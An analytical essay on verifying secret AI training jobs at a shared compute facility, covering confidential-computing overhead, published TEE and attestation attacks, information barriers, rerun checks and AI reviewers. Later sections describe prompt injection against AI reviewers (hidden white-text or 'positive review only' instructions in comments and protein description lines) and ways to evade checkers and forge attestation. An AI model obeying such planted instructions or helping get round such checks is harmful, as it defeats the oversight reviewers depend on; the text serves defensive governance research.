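*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% said their organisations were using confidential computing in regular operation and another 57% said they were testing it. This is good evidence that the technology works well enough to sell, but it is not evidence about screening, because these services hide data from an operator and do not give a sceptical outsider a verdict on its contents.

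### The price in speed

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran on CPUs in Amazon's cloud and produced 1.84 tokens a second, while an unprotected GPU produced 202. Most of that gap came from the lack of a GPU, since a comparable CPU without the protection produced only 2.04 tokens a second.

Protection on GPUs now has much less performance overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight B200s, a newer chip than the H100. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that benefits from reports of low overhead, but they also publish some unfavorable results.

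| Job | Extra time or lost output |
| --- | --- |
| Answering questions on one GPU, with adjusted software | Under 1% |
| Answering questions on one GPU, with software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Answering questions on eight GPUs, model with 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, which fits the better figures for models answering questions. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results at every step.

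If the 13% figure held for the protein model, one pass over the data would take about 13 hours instead of 11.5. If the whole ten-day job took 13% longer, the $370,000 bill would rise by about $48,000. A firm that spent years collecting its data would probably pay that, but a university group using public data would have little reason to.

### Can the protection cover 512 GPUs?

Confidential computing can protect jobs that run on more than one GPU. NVIDIA lists protected jobs on all eight GPUs of an H100 server as generally available with version 12.8 of its CUDA software, first released in early 2025. Asad and Grunseid measured eight B200s with encrypted traffic between them. Ansari's April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats an earlier paper's statement that such jobs are not yet supported, which was already out of date.

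NVIDIA says its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends this protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The company calls it the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment" (NVIDIA) and says the chips are in full production (NVIDIA). Independent measurements of protected jobs on the rack do not seem to be available yet.

Ansari's doubt is still reasonable for jobs larger than one rack. The biotechnology firm's 512 GPUs would fill 64 eight-GPU servers, or most of eight racks. Normally a GPU passes data straight to the network card, but Asad and Grunseid report that the protected mode blocks this. The data must instead go through the main processor, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU.

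If each of the 64 servers held one copy of the protein model, every GPU would exchange roughly 35 gigabytes of updates with the other servers at each training step. That exchange would take about 3.5 seconds on the encrypted path and 0.7 seconds on a fast unprotected link. The whole step should last only about eight seconds. The GPUs can do some of the exchange while they compute, so the actual time lost would probably be smaller. Asad and Grunseid did not measure jobs across several servers. They expect a new standard for connecting devices to remove the encrypted path's detour once chips and network cards support it.

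The firm could avoid the problem by requesting fewer chips. At the H100's speed, 72 GPUs would finish one pass over the data in about three and a half days, and the Rubin chips are several times faster. The declared training would therefore fit comfortably in one protected rack, and the reviewer already had a reason to offer fewer.

### What perfect chips would still miss

The firm has read the checker and can run it on its own machines as often as it likes, so it could evade the check without breaking the hardware. If the checker flags any protein at least 80% identical to a listed toxin, a dishonest firm could alter its sequences until they scored 79%. The reviewer can make this harder by sealing the list of toxins, as the evaluators of Google's model sealed their prompts, so that the firm can read the program but not the list. The firm would still learn something about the list from each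 refusal, so the reviewer would also have to limit the number of attempts.

Applicants would find it harder to rehearse against a checker that used an AI model to read the files, but Bicakci warns that they can hide instructions to the model in their submissions, for example as white text on a white page. Cleaning the files first reduces this risk but does not remove it. Attestation would not reveal hidden instructions, because it proves which program produced the verdict and "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

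The hash covers only what was in the files at the time of the check. A training script could pass with harmless proteins and later download other proteins or new code. Similarly, Trask and colleagues point out that if the protected machine's own software accepts remote logins, an administrator can change the code after the chip has signed the hashes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that can prove which website a program fetched its data from, but such a proof does not show that the data are correct, let alone harmless.

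The simplest remedy is to block outside connections during the run. This would work for the protein job, because all its data are in the upload, but not for a job that trains a model to use the web or other outside services. Approved code may also still do something the checker did not foresee, such as behave differently after a certain date.

A reviewer who reads code in a locked room can pursue a suspicion by opening another file or asking the engineer about an odd function. The back door in XZ Utils was found by pursuing a similar suspicion. A checker runs only the tests written into it, so a reviewer with a new suspicion about a sealed workload would need a new checker, which the firm would have to read and approve first. The firm would then know what the reviewer suspected and could withdraw the job.

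Confidential computing also makes it harder for the operator to investigate misuse. In an ordinary data centre, staff who suspect misuse can look at the files. When GPUs run in protected mode, staff have only outside measurements, such as electricity use and network traffic. This mode also disables detailed profiling of GPU programs, because profiling could leak secrets.

Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis later. The facility could encrypt such a log so that it opens only with keys from both the firm and the reviewer. A firm with something to hide would withhold its key, so the two sides would have to agree before the run to treat withholding it as a violation.

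## Does confidential computing hold against the operator and the host state?

The checker, the protected training run and the jointly locked log all depend on confidential computing to stop whoever runs the machine from reading the workload. *SoK* (2025), a study of whom customers of protected cloud machines still have to trust, describes the aim as keeping out cloud administrators and the privileged software they control. Researchers defeated this protection several times between October 2025 and November 2026, once with parts costing $159.

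### What researchers have broken

Most of these findings concern the main processor, not the GPU. Intel's trusted execution environments are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from the hypervisor, the operator-controlled program that manages a server's virtual machines. NVIDIA's protected GPUs need a protected main processor, so a weakness in that processor affects them too.

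| Finding | Products affected | Access required | Equipment cost | What the researchers showed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's protected GPUs | A short visit to the server, and control of its software | Under $1,000 | Secret keys read, attestation forged | Intel and AMD call physical attacks out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
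| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the server's software | None | Protected memory read, attestation forged | AMD issued firmware fixes |
| Attested-connection flaw, July 2026 | Services using attested TLS, including one behind WhatsApp | Control of network traffic, and one compromised machine anywhere | Depends on the compromised machine | A customer can verify one server and send data to another | A standards group is working on safer methods |
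| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | One brief visit, and control of the server's software | $159 | On Intel TDX, protected memory read and attestation forged | The team told both makers in advance; both exclude physical attacks |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and start-up software, and a device such as a graphics card | Nothing a GPU server lacks | Protected memory read and changed, attestation forged | AMD firmware dated August; update for server makers planned for December |
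| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | None | A disk-encryption key and other data read | AMD microcode dated August; update for server makers planned for November |

DDRop (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most serious of these attacks for a facility. It uses a small circuit board that someone can install in a server within minutes. After that one visit, the attacker works entirely through software. The parts cost $159 per system when ordering ten, excluding assembly and research. The team has released the designs, so a state would not have to repeat the research.

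*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (Khandelwal, 2026) reports that researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original data, so the victim showed no sign of tampering. This worked only in Intel's default mode. Intel's stricter mode prevents it, but the researchers could forge attestation in both modes. On AMD's processors, they could interfere with protected machines but did not report forging attestation.

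TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also requires someone to install hardware in the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an estimate of three minutes for the attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a blockchain research forum, gives about 15 minutes. The researchers extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports, then forged a report with nonsensical contents that passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. They also ran GPU jobs without confidential computing protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

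The Mior and Skyfall attacks do not require anyone to open the server. Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), but its researchers tested only one processor model. Skyfall's researchers altered the victim's software to make the encryption key easier to catch. They say a real attacker could use an existing technique instead.

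The attested-connection flaw is in attested TLS, not in a chip. Attested TLS sets up an encrypted connection while confirming that a genuine protected machine is at the other end. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's report while the customer encrypted data to a malicious server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

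*RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, says that an attacker could divert a connection with the attestation key of "any machine in the world". TEE.fail showed one way to obtain such a key. An attacker could therefore use a key from a poorly guarded server elsewhere to capture an applicant's data, even if the facility itself is well guarded.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the flaw discredits one way of binding attestation to a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and says its design already includes the fix, which is to verify the machine before sending secrets. The biotechnology firm's key release would follow this pattern, so an attacker who only relayed a genuine report could not open the firm's files. But an attacker with a stolen attestation key could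 sign a new report containing the attacker's own public key, and the firm would then encrypt its file key for the attacker.

### Which findings an update can fix

AMD can repair Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall with new firmware or microcode, the low-level software inside its processors. Applicants can sometimes check whether the operator has installed such a fix. For example, AMD says that a protected machine can confirm the repair of an earlier flaw, found by Google researchers, through its attestation report. The biotechnology firm could program its computer to withhold the decryption key from any server that lacks the latest fixes.

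But three attacks published within 13 months all corrupt the same table, which records who owns each part of a server's memory. They are RMPocalypse (October 2025), Fabricked and Mior, and they come from overlapping groups of researchers. The Mior team says the flaw it found is separate from the one Fabricked used and that the earlier repair did not address it. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) counted more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD addressed in November 2026, though these covered all kinds of products.

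Protected machines also remain vulnerable between a flaw's discovery and its repair. ETH Zurich told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fixes for its newer server processors to late November and December. During those months, the researchers could have read protected machines. A state that found such a flaw would have no reason to tell AMD, and the facility could remain exposed for years.

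TEE.fail and DDRop are much harder to repair. Both exploit properties of the memory encryption built into the processor, and microcode cannot fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, according to the forum post on physical integrity. Software countermeasures could reduce the risk from TEE.fail, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers expect them to be expensive. DDRop works because the processor does not check whether the encrypted data it reads are current. Because the designers left out this check to let the encryption cover a cloud server's large memory, adding it would almost certainly require new processors.

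A facility that opened in 2027 with existing servers would probably have both weaknesses until it replaced those servers. Intel's stricter mode would help against attempts to read memory directly, but it would not stop an operator from using a forged report to persuade the firm to release its key.

### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no response to TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) likewise said the research did not change its position on such attacks.

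This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud service. Customers mostly fear hackers and dishonest administrators. The cloud company has guards and would lose business if it installed spying devices in its own servers. Protection against someone who can open the server is expensive, and most customers would not want to pay for it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the servers and can open them. They say attacks could realistically come through insiders with access to the racks, tampering during delivery, or physical access compelled by police or governments. An Ars Technica article, copied by Wombatech (2025), blames both large and small companies for exaggerated promises and misconceptions about these products.

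AMD does not apply the boundary of its guarantee rigidly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that required physical access and fell outside the guarantee, but AMD issued fixes in December 2025. This suggests that AMD's response depends on the cost of a repair as well as the type of attack. Some attacks that need no physical access also fall outside the guarantee. AMD's *TDXRay* excludes methods that let an operator track which parts of memory a protected machine uses and when. Such traces would not reveal all of the biotechnology firm's protein data, but they might reveal something about its routine for turning proteins into tokens.

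For a shared facility, the researchers have the better argument. The host state is one of the parties that applicants fear, and it can always get into the building. A guarantee that excludes physical attacks therefore doesn't cover the main concern of an applicant who fears the host state, even if the exclusion is reasonable for a company renting servers from Microsoft.

### How much protection remains against each thief

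Other users would find it very hard to steal the protein data. The attacks on processors all require control of the hypervisor, and a rival with an ordinary account would first have to break out of its own virtual machine to get it. Even then, DDRop and TEE.fail would require someone inside the building.

Confidential computing also works well against casual theft by staff. With the latest fixes installed, an administrator would need access to the machine hall to use DDRop or TEE.fail. The facility could bar anyone with an administrator's account from the hall. A thief would then need an accomplice, though only for one short visit.

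The host state could arrange both kinds of access through a national operator, and new servers may pass through the state's customs before anyone else sees them. If each server holds a full copy of the model and the key to the data, the state would need to alter only one of the 64 servers in the biotechnology firm's original request.

All these attacks were laboratory demonstrations, and The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail elsewhere. That is weak reassurance, because a victim of DDRop might not notice anything wrong. Applicants can reasonably rely on confidential computing to protect them from rivals and dishonest employees, but they should assume that, without extra physical safeguards, the host could read anything it considered worth the effort.

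### Forged attestation can deceive the reviewer

The firm relies on attestation to decide whether it is safe to release its key, and the reviewer relies on it to confirm that the agreed checker examined the files. Someone who can forge an attestation report can deceive either of them.

Suppose the host state's own AI company applies to run a prohibited training job. The operator could forge a record that the agreed checker had approved the job, even though the checker never ran. A reviewer in another country would see a genuine signature and the correct hash. The reviewer could not rely on the GPUs' reports instead, because TEE.fail also let GPU jobs pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

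The reviewer would still have the electricity and network records, which the host would also have to falsify. But the reviewer could not use those records to tell toxin data from enzyme data. When the question is about data, a successful forgery could leave the reviewer less informed but more confident than an honest summary would.

This gives the reviewer a reason to share the cost of physical protection. A facility might otherwise offer guards and sealed servers only to worried applicants who pay extra. But the reviewer benefits most from these protections when the applicant and the operator are on the same side, and then the applicant will not ask for them.

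### Trusting the chipmaker and its government

Even if the chips had no flaws, both sides would still have to trust the companies that make them. Anyone who controlled the signing keys behind a manufacturer's certificates could make a fake chip's reports pass every check. The manufacturer also signs the firmware, so it could approve a version with a hidden weakness.

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are subject to American law, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025. No public evidence shows that Washington has demanded signing keys or hidden weaknesses from any of them, but other governments are still worried. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and NVIDIA denied that there were any. SC Media lists Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, among the European authorities questioning whether confidential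 computing can make a cloud truly independent while customers must still trust the manufacturer.

The facility would also depend on the chipmaker for security updates. If relations between the United States and the host state broke down and the United States blocked exports of those updates, flaws like Mior would remain unpatched while instructions for exploiting them were freely available.

In July 2025, three months before TEE.fail, Baker and colleagues thought that security features inside AI chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, with the smallest margin of error. But they also saw "severe security challenges", giving untrusted suppliers as their main example, and warned that states might have to replace insecure chips. They expected that anyone determined to cheat could get around these features until research made substantial progress.

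A rival state would want to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, with nothing added, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Inspectors would have to scan the chip's layout and compare it with the design files. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a scan that detailed usually destroys the chip, so inspectors could check only a sample. Baker and colleagues also call for open, heavily vetted designs for the security features, which leading manufacturers would have to adopt. NVIDIA might agree to publish the design of a small security component, but is unlikely to publish the whole chip's design because it earns most of its money from chips that nobody else can copy.

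### Remedies, mostly untested

**Binding attestation to a known location.** When the servers arrive, the applicants' representatives could record the identity of each processor and GPU, and applicants would then accept reports only from machines on that list. This would stop an attacker from using a key stolen elsewhere. A time limit on replies could also help. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate which country a chip is in, and it had demonstrated the software privately.

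But the host state already has the listed servers in the right country. If it extracted a key from one of them, a fake machine in the next room would pass both tests. Location checks therefore do little against the host, though they are useful against outsiders.

**Chips from more than one maker.** The reviewer could run the checker on an Intel server and an AMD server and require both to approve the workload. If a forger had a 10% chance of breaking each, and the two were independent, the chance of a false approval would fall to 1%. But the firm's files would be open on both servers, and the chance that at least one leaked them would rise:

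1 − 0.9^2 = 19%

This arrangement would make the reviewer more secure but the applicant less so. The assumption that the two makers are independent is also doubtful, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both. Adding a Chinese processor would reduce the dependence on the US government, but not necessarily the technical overlap, since the Chinese company Hygon based its server processors on a design licensed from AMD. Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement for screening AI workloads. It would hardly be possible for the training itself, since the model has to run on somebody's GPUs.

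**Tamper-evident enclosures.** Banks have long kept their most important cryptographic keys in small devices that erase the keys if someone opens the case. Chipmakers can also protect against physical attack when customers pay for it. AMD announced tamper-resistant Versal chips in November 2026 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*), but these are a separate line from its EPYC server processors. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that someone still has to design and manufacture.

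A cheaper option is to put seals on ordinary server cases. Nuclear inspectors have used seals for decades, mostly on containers and cameras that people rarely need to open. But in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of seal and found a quick, low-tech way to defeat every one. If someone inspected a seal once a month, the host state would have plenty of time between inspections to practise defeating it.

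Guards from several states could watch the servers from delivery onwards and accompany every technician. To install a DDRop board unnoticed, the host would then have to deceive or recruit guards from a state that wanted to catch it. Guards would also make seals more useful, because nobody would have a month alone with the seals. International inspectorates have long watched equipment in other people's buildings, but no confidential-computing centre guarded by rival states seems to exist.

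The guards' hardest task would be supervising repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a facility with 10,000 GPUs would have about five a day. Restarting the job would solve many of them, but others would require someone to open a server and replace a part. Any replacement part could carry a hidden device, so the guards would need to include someone who knew what the inside of a GPU server should look like.

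## Could a jointly guarded cluster return only a verdict?

Checking a workload takes far fewer machines than running it, so two sides that distrust each other could put a few servers in one room and guard them together. This would avoid the difficulty of guarding 10,000 GPUs through five repairs a day. The trusted cluster would take in all of an applicant's code, data and weights and let out almost nothing except a verdict. Walls and guards would protect this material, so it could stay secret even if the chips' own protection had a flaw.

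### A green light beside a warhead

Arms-control researchers have spent decades on a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector could help, but its readings would also reveal something about the design, which the owner has to keep secret. The researchers' solution is an information barrier, equipment that processes the readings out of sight and shows only whether the object passes or fails.

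According to Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, the owner must be sure that the equipment does not disclose anything sensitive, and the inspector must be sure that the displayed result is authentic. *Information barriers and authentication*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls the inspector's side the "authentication problem". An inspector who doubts the displayed result will want to see the readings behind it, but an owner who fears a leak will want to control the equipment, and could then rig it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron therefore treat the two kinds of assurance together in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*.

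In 2007, Britain and Norway began developing a simple and fairly cheap barrier. Hoibraten (2011) reports that they agreed on a design and built one prototype in each country. A gamma-ray detector fed a control unit, which showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red one if it was not. The exercise used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of fissile material. This is good evidence that two governments can agree on such a device, but the exercise did not test whether the device could keep a real secret. The UK Government's *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* describes a barrier as "only as good as the level of trust in it".

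Trust is easier to establish when the measurement is simple. One American system recognises a plutonium component by comparing just 16 numbers with a stored template. More complicated measurements need more complicated processors. According to *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, information barriers help reassure the owner but make it harder for the inspector to trust the equipment.

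*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the owner provide the hardware that handles the secret readings, the inspector provide the program that runs on it, and each side bring its own display. The owner then has less reason to fear a hidden transmitter, and the inspector does not have to trust a display that the owner built.

### Who owns the machines and who guards the door

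A trusted cluster would apply the same idea to computing. In Baker and colleagues' version, the reviewer supplies, secures and runs the machines, so it has reason to believe their results. The applicant controls the "outer room" around them. The applicant's guards search everyone who leaves, check that screens show only what they should, and block stray wires and radio signals, perhaps with a metal cage around the room. If the applicant knows what the tests should output, its guards can check the content of each message as well as its length.

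This arrangement requires less trust from the applicant than confidential computing does. The biotechnology firm would not need to know whether the reviewer's chips contained a back door, because anyone stealing data would still have to get it past the firm's own guards. A guard might take a bribe, but Baker and colleagues point out that companies already accept this risk in their own data centres.

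The reviewer's machines would still contain the firm's files after the check. The guards would have to keep every disk on site until someone had erased or destroyed it, including disks from servers that needed repair.

A government could provide guards more easily than a small firm could. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, which is a lot for a company that wants ten days of computing. Several applicants could hire guards together, or a firm could use guards from its home state, but either way the firm would have to trust someone who might also work for a rival.

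*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a more balanced arrangement called a neutral mutually verified data centre. A third country or an international body would run it, and both sides would inspect and monitor the hardware. Normally, nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each side might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the memory if it feared an attack on the building. An applicant that expected to fail could use this right to stop the check, so the rules would have to treat a wiped job as unapproved.

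The mutual inspection is hard because neither side can fully examine a finished AI chip without destroying it. The neutral location helps both sides, but the host country could still seize the building by force. The right to wipe the memory is useful only if someone can exercise it in time.

Harack and colleagues also suggest that neutral data centres could train models as well as check them. This would suit a shared facility, because an applicant's files would not have to leave the building for a check. They describe hardware that encrypts the finished weights with two keys, one from each side. The reviewer would release its key after the model passed. Until then, the biotechnology firm could not take away a usable copy, and the reviewer could not read the weights.

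### What the cluster could run

The cluster could start by checking that the training code has the structure of training code. Ordinary training repeats one calculation thousands of times:

new weights = old weights + adjustment(gradients so far)

A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Baker and colleagues suggest that applicants submit separate functions to measure the error, calculate the gradient and adjust the weights. The cluster would supply the loop that connects these functions and prevent each one from reaching anything else. The cluster could also replace the gradient function with a standard one and check whether the results agreed. The function that adjusts the weights could be limited to 10,000 characters.

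These restrictions would stop a dishonest applicant from submitting "training" code that only copies in finished weights hidden in a data file. The function that measures the error contains the model, so the reviewer could concentrate its other tests there. Some applicants would have to write one version of their code that is easy to check and another that runs fast, and the cluster would compare the two versions' outputs.

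The structure of the code does not show what the data contain, so the cluster would also examine the data. It could count how often each token appears and compare the frequencies with those expected for the type of data the applicant declared. In natural proteins, for example, leucine makes up about a tenth of the amino acids and tryptophan about a hundredth. If the biotechnology firm disguised its sequences by swapping the letters that stand for amino acids, the counts would not match these proportions. Counting would not distinguish toxins from enzymes, because both can contain ordinary proportions of amino acids. The cluster could also run an existing protein model on the data to see how closely they resemble that model's training data.

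Origin checks examine where the data came from. The firm could show where a random sample of its sequences appears in a public database, or ask an outside supplier to confirm that it provided them. For artificial data, the firm could submit the program that generated them. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could plant material in a public dataset in advance, and that a supplier could collude with the applicant. The firm's own laboratory data would be the hardest to trace and are probably what it most wants to protect.

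### Rerunning part of the job

None of these checks proves that the firm ran the code it submitted on the data it submitted. The cluster could test this by rerunning parts of the job. The firm would save the state of its training at regular intervals and register a fingerprint of each save. The reviewer would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the save at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the save at the end.

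If the firm saved its 5,000-step run every 50 steps, the saves would divide it into 100 segments. Each segment took about seven minutes on 512 GPUs, so a cluster of 64 similar GPUs would need a little under an hour to repeat one and about nine hours to repeat ten. If 20 of the 100 segments were false, ten picked at random would include at least one false segment about 90% of the time. But the firm would have to keep about 100 terabytes of saves until the reviewer had chosen which segments to repeat.

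An applicant who cheats carefully would falsify as little as possible. Baker and colleagues describe "glueing", in which an applicant joins records from different training runs and presents them as one. Only the joins are false, so a reviewer who checked ten of 100 segments at random would have a 10% chance of finding a single join. A better defence is to test every segment with a method that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The reviewer could also require the program to process the data in a random order that the applicant does not control, so that the applicant could not arrange the data to produce a chosen result. Models usually perform better on examples they have just been trained on, and another test checks for this effect.

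Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested several of these defences in 2023. Baker and colleagues call the experimental evidence limited and say that new attacks remain possible, though any attack would face many constraints. Honest reruns may also produce slightly different results, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. The reviewer would have to allow small differences, and a dishonest applicant could try to hide a change within that allowance.

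Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that rerunning part of a job could verify almost everything about it, including the model's design, the settings and the data. They rate the method's feasibility as medium, say it needs one to five years of development, and call the mutually trusted computers it requires "a tall order". Even a perfect rerun would confirm only that the firm trained the model on the declared proteins, and wouldn't show whether those proteins were harmless.

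### An AI system as the reviewer

Fixed tests cannot be adapted to unexpected findings, and human reviewers remember what they read. An AI reviewer could read all 75,000 lines of the firm's code, write a new test when something looked odd, and then have its memory erased. This would solve a large part of the confidentiality problem if the reviewer were accurate and hard to fool.

Nobody seems to have published error rates for AI systems that screen training workloads, so the evidence on their accuracy is indirect. The nearest large test was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams' automated systems together found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, or about four-fifths of them. Models have improved much since then, so a current system would probably do better. But the contest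 may have been easier than screening workloads, because the systems could run the software as well as read it, and the organisers had not designed the flaws to deceive an AI reader.

Bicakci studies grant reviewing, where applicants also want a favourable decision, and cites work by Sandström and Thelwall. They found that language models' scores partly agreed with experts' scores but also varied with a proposal's framing, length and institution. A facility could remove the applicant's name before the review, though a model might still recognise a well-known company's code.

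Even a fairly accurate AI reviewer would raise many false alarms, because most applicants are probably honest. Suppose ten of 1,000 jobs a year are dishonest, and the AI catches 80% of those but flags 5% of honest jobs. It would raise eight correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about six out of seven flagged jobs would be honest. The 5% is an assumption, and a facility would need to measure the real figure before it let an AI system refuse anyone.

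The material under review can also mislead the reviewer. Nikkei Asia reported in *'Positive review only'* (2025) finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. Some told the AI to give only positive reviews. The biotechnology firm could hide such an instruction, for example, in programmers' comments, which can contain any text, or in the line of free text that protein files usually have above each sequence.

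Bicakci proposes removing invisible characters and hidden fields, looking for text that resembles an instruction, and recording everything suspicious. A facility could also delete all comments and description lines. But function names and error messages are text too, and the reviewer may need them to understand the program. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against hidden instructions and similar attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

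Those attackers could adapt their methods to each defence. An applicant could do the same if the AI reviewer were a public model, because the applicant could practise on it beforehand. A secret model would be harder to prepare for, but the applicant could not inspect it for bias or hidden behaviour. If a leading AI company supplied the model, its competitors would have good reason to ask whether it treated that company's own jobs more leniently. Scher and Thiergart think a mutually trusted AI system could verify complex properties without exposing secrets, but say this would require favourable developments in AI.

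The AI reviewer's own weights would also need protection from the applicant. Baker and colleagues treat them as part of the reviewer's confidential tests, which the cluster protects in the same way as the applicant's files. In their design, the weights stay on the reviewer's machines, and the applicant's guards control entry but not the computers. As a last defence, the reviewer would have the right to wipe the memory if the guards tried to break in.

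### How much can a thousand verdicts reveal?

One answer of yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so both sides can calculate the most that a series of verdicts could leak. The firm's finished model has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

70 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.12 × 10^12 bits

A thousand verdicts could carry at most 1,000 bits, enough for 62 of those 70 billion weights. At a thousand verdicts a year, copying the whole model would take more than a billion years, but some of the firm's other secrets are much smaller and could leak through far fewer verdicts.

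| Item | Approximate size in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Finished weights | 1,120,000,000,000 |
| Protein data | More than 300,000,000,000 |
| Routine of 300 lines for turning proteins into tokens | 96,000 |
| Two-page written report | 40,000 |
| Sequence of one enzyme with 200 amino acids | 860 |
| One-sentence description of a training method | 800 |
| Learning rate, if there are about 1,000 plausible values | 10 |

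The learning rate controls how much the model adjusts at each step. A dishonest reviewer could find it with ten yes-or-no questions, each asking whether it was above the middle of the remaining range. A thousand well-chosen questions could reveal the firm's best enzyme, though not the rest of its 100 million proteins. Text compresses well, so the real sizes of the report and the description are smaller than the table suggests. But a two-page report could still contain the learning rate, the idea behind the tokenising routine and several other secrets.

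Restricting the output to verdicts therefore protects weights and large datasets very well, but protects ideas much less. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction, warning that a few kilobytes of output could be enough to leak an algorithm.

These figures are upper limits, and a test written in good faith would usually reveal less. If a test passes 90% of jobs, each result carries about 0.47 bits on average, most of it about whether the job is permitted. To steal the learning rate, the reviewer would need tests designed for that purpose, and the firm could refuse them if it could read them. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate, each proposing tests and objecting to any of the other's that reveal too much.

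A reviewer has good reason to keep some tests secret, but the firm cannot object to a test it has not seen. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test that checks whether a military AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer is a single bit, but it could reveal a weakness in a country's defences. A reviewer helping a rival company could similarly test whether the protein model had learned about a particular enzyme. Harack and colleagues suggest letting assessors from neutral countries examine the secret tests, or using public programs to check the tests, but they do not regard the problem as solved.

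The timing of a verdict can also leak information. If the light can come on at any second of the day, a malicious program could encode up to 16 extra bits in its choice of moment. The two sides could prevent this by showing the result at a fixed hour. They could also limit the number of verdicts. At one verdict per job and ten jobs a year, the firm could lose at most ten bits a year, which is still about enough to reveal a learning rate.

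### When the light is red

A refusal without reasons is hard to contest. The biotechnology firm would not know whether it had included a real toxin, exceeded a limit or formatted a file badly. It could change something and apply again, but each attempt would take time and could look like an effort to probe the tests.

The cluster could give the firm a detailed explanation while telling the reviewer only that the job had failed. This would not expose the firm's secrets, because the firm already knows what its files contain, but it would reveal how the reviewer's tests work. If the explanation named the suspicious protein, an honest firm could remove it, but a dishonest firm could learn to disguise it. A possible compromise is to tell the firm which rule it had broken and keep the exact test secret.

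Some disputes would need a human reviewer who could see more. Baker and colleagues describe a gradual escalation in which the reviewer would first ask for clarification and run more tests on the suspicious part. If that did not settle the matter, the tests could output more information. People could then read the files, starting with the applicant's own employees and ending, if necessary, with the reviewer's staff. In an extreme case, the reviewer could demand that the applicant stop computing during the investigation.

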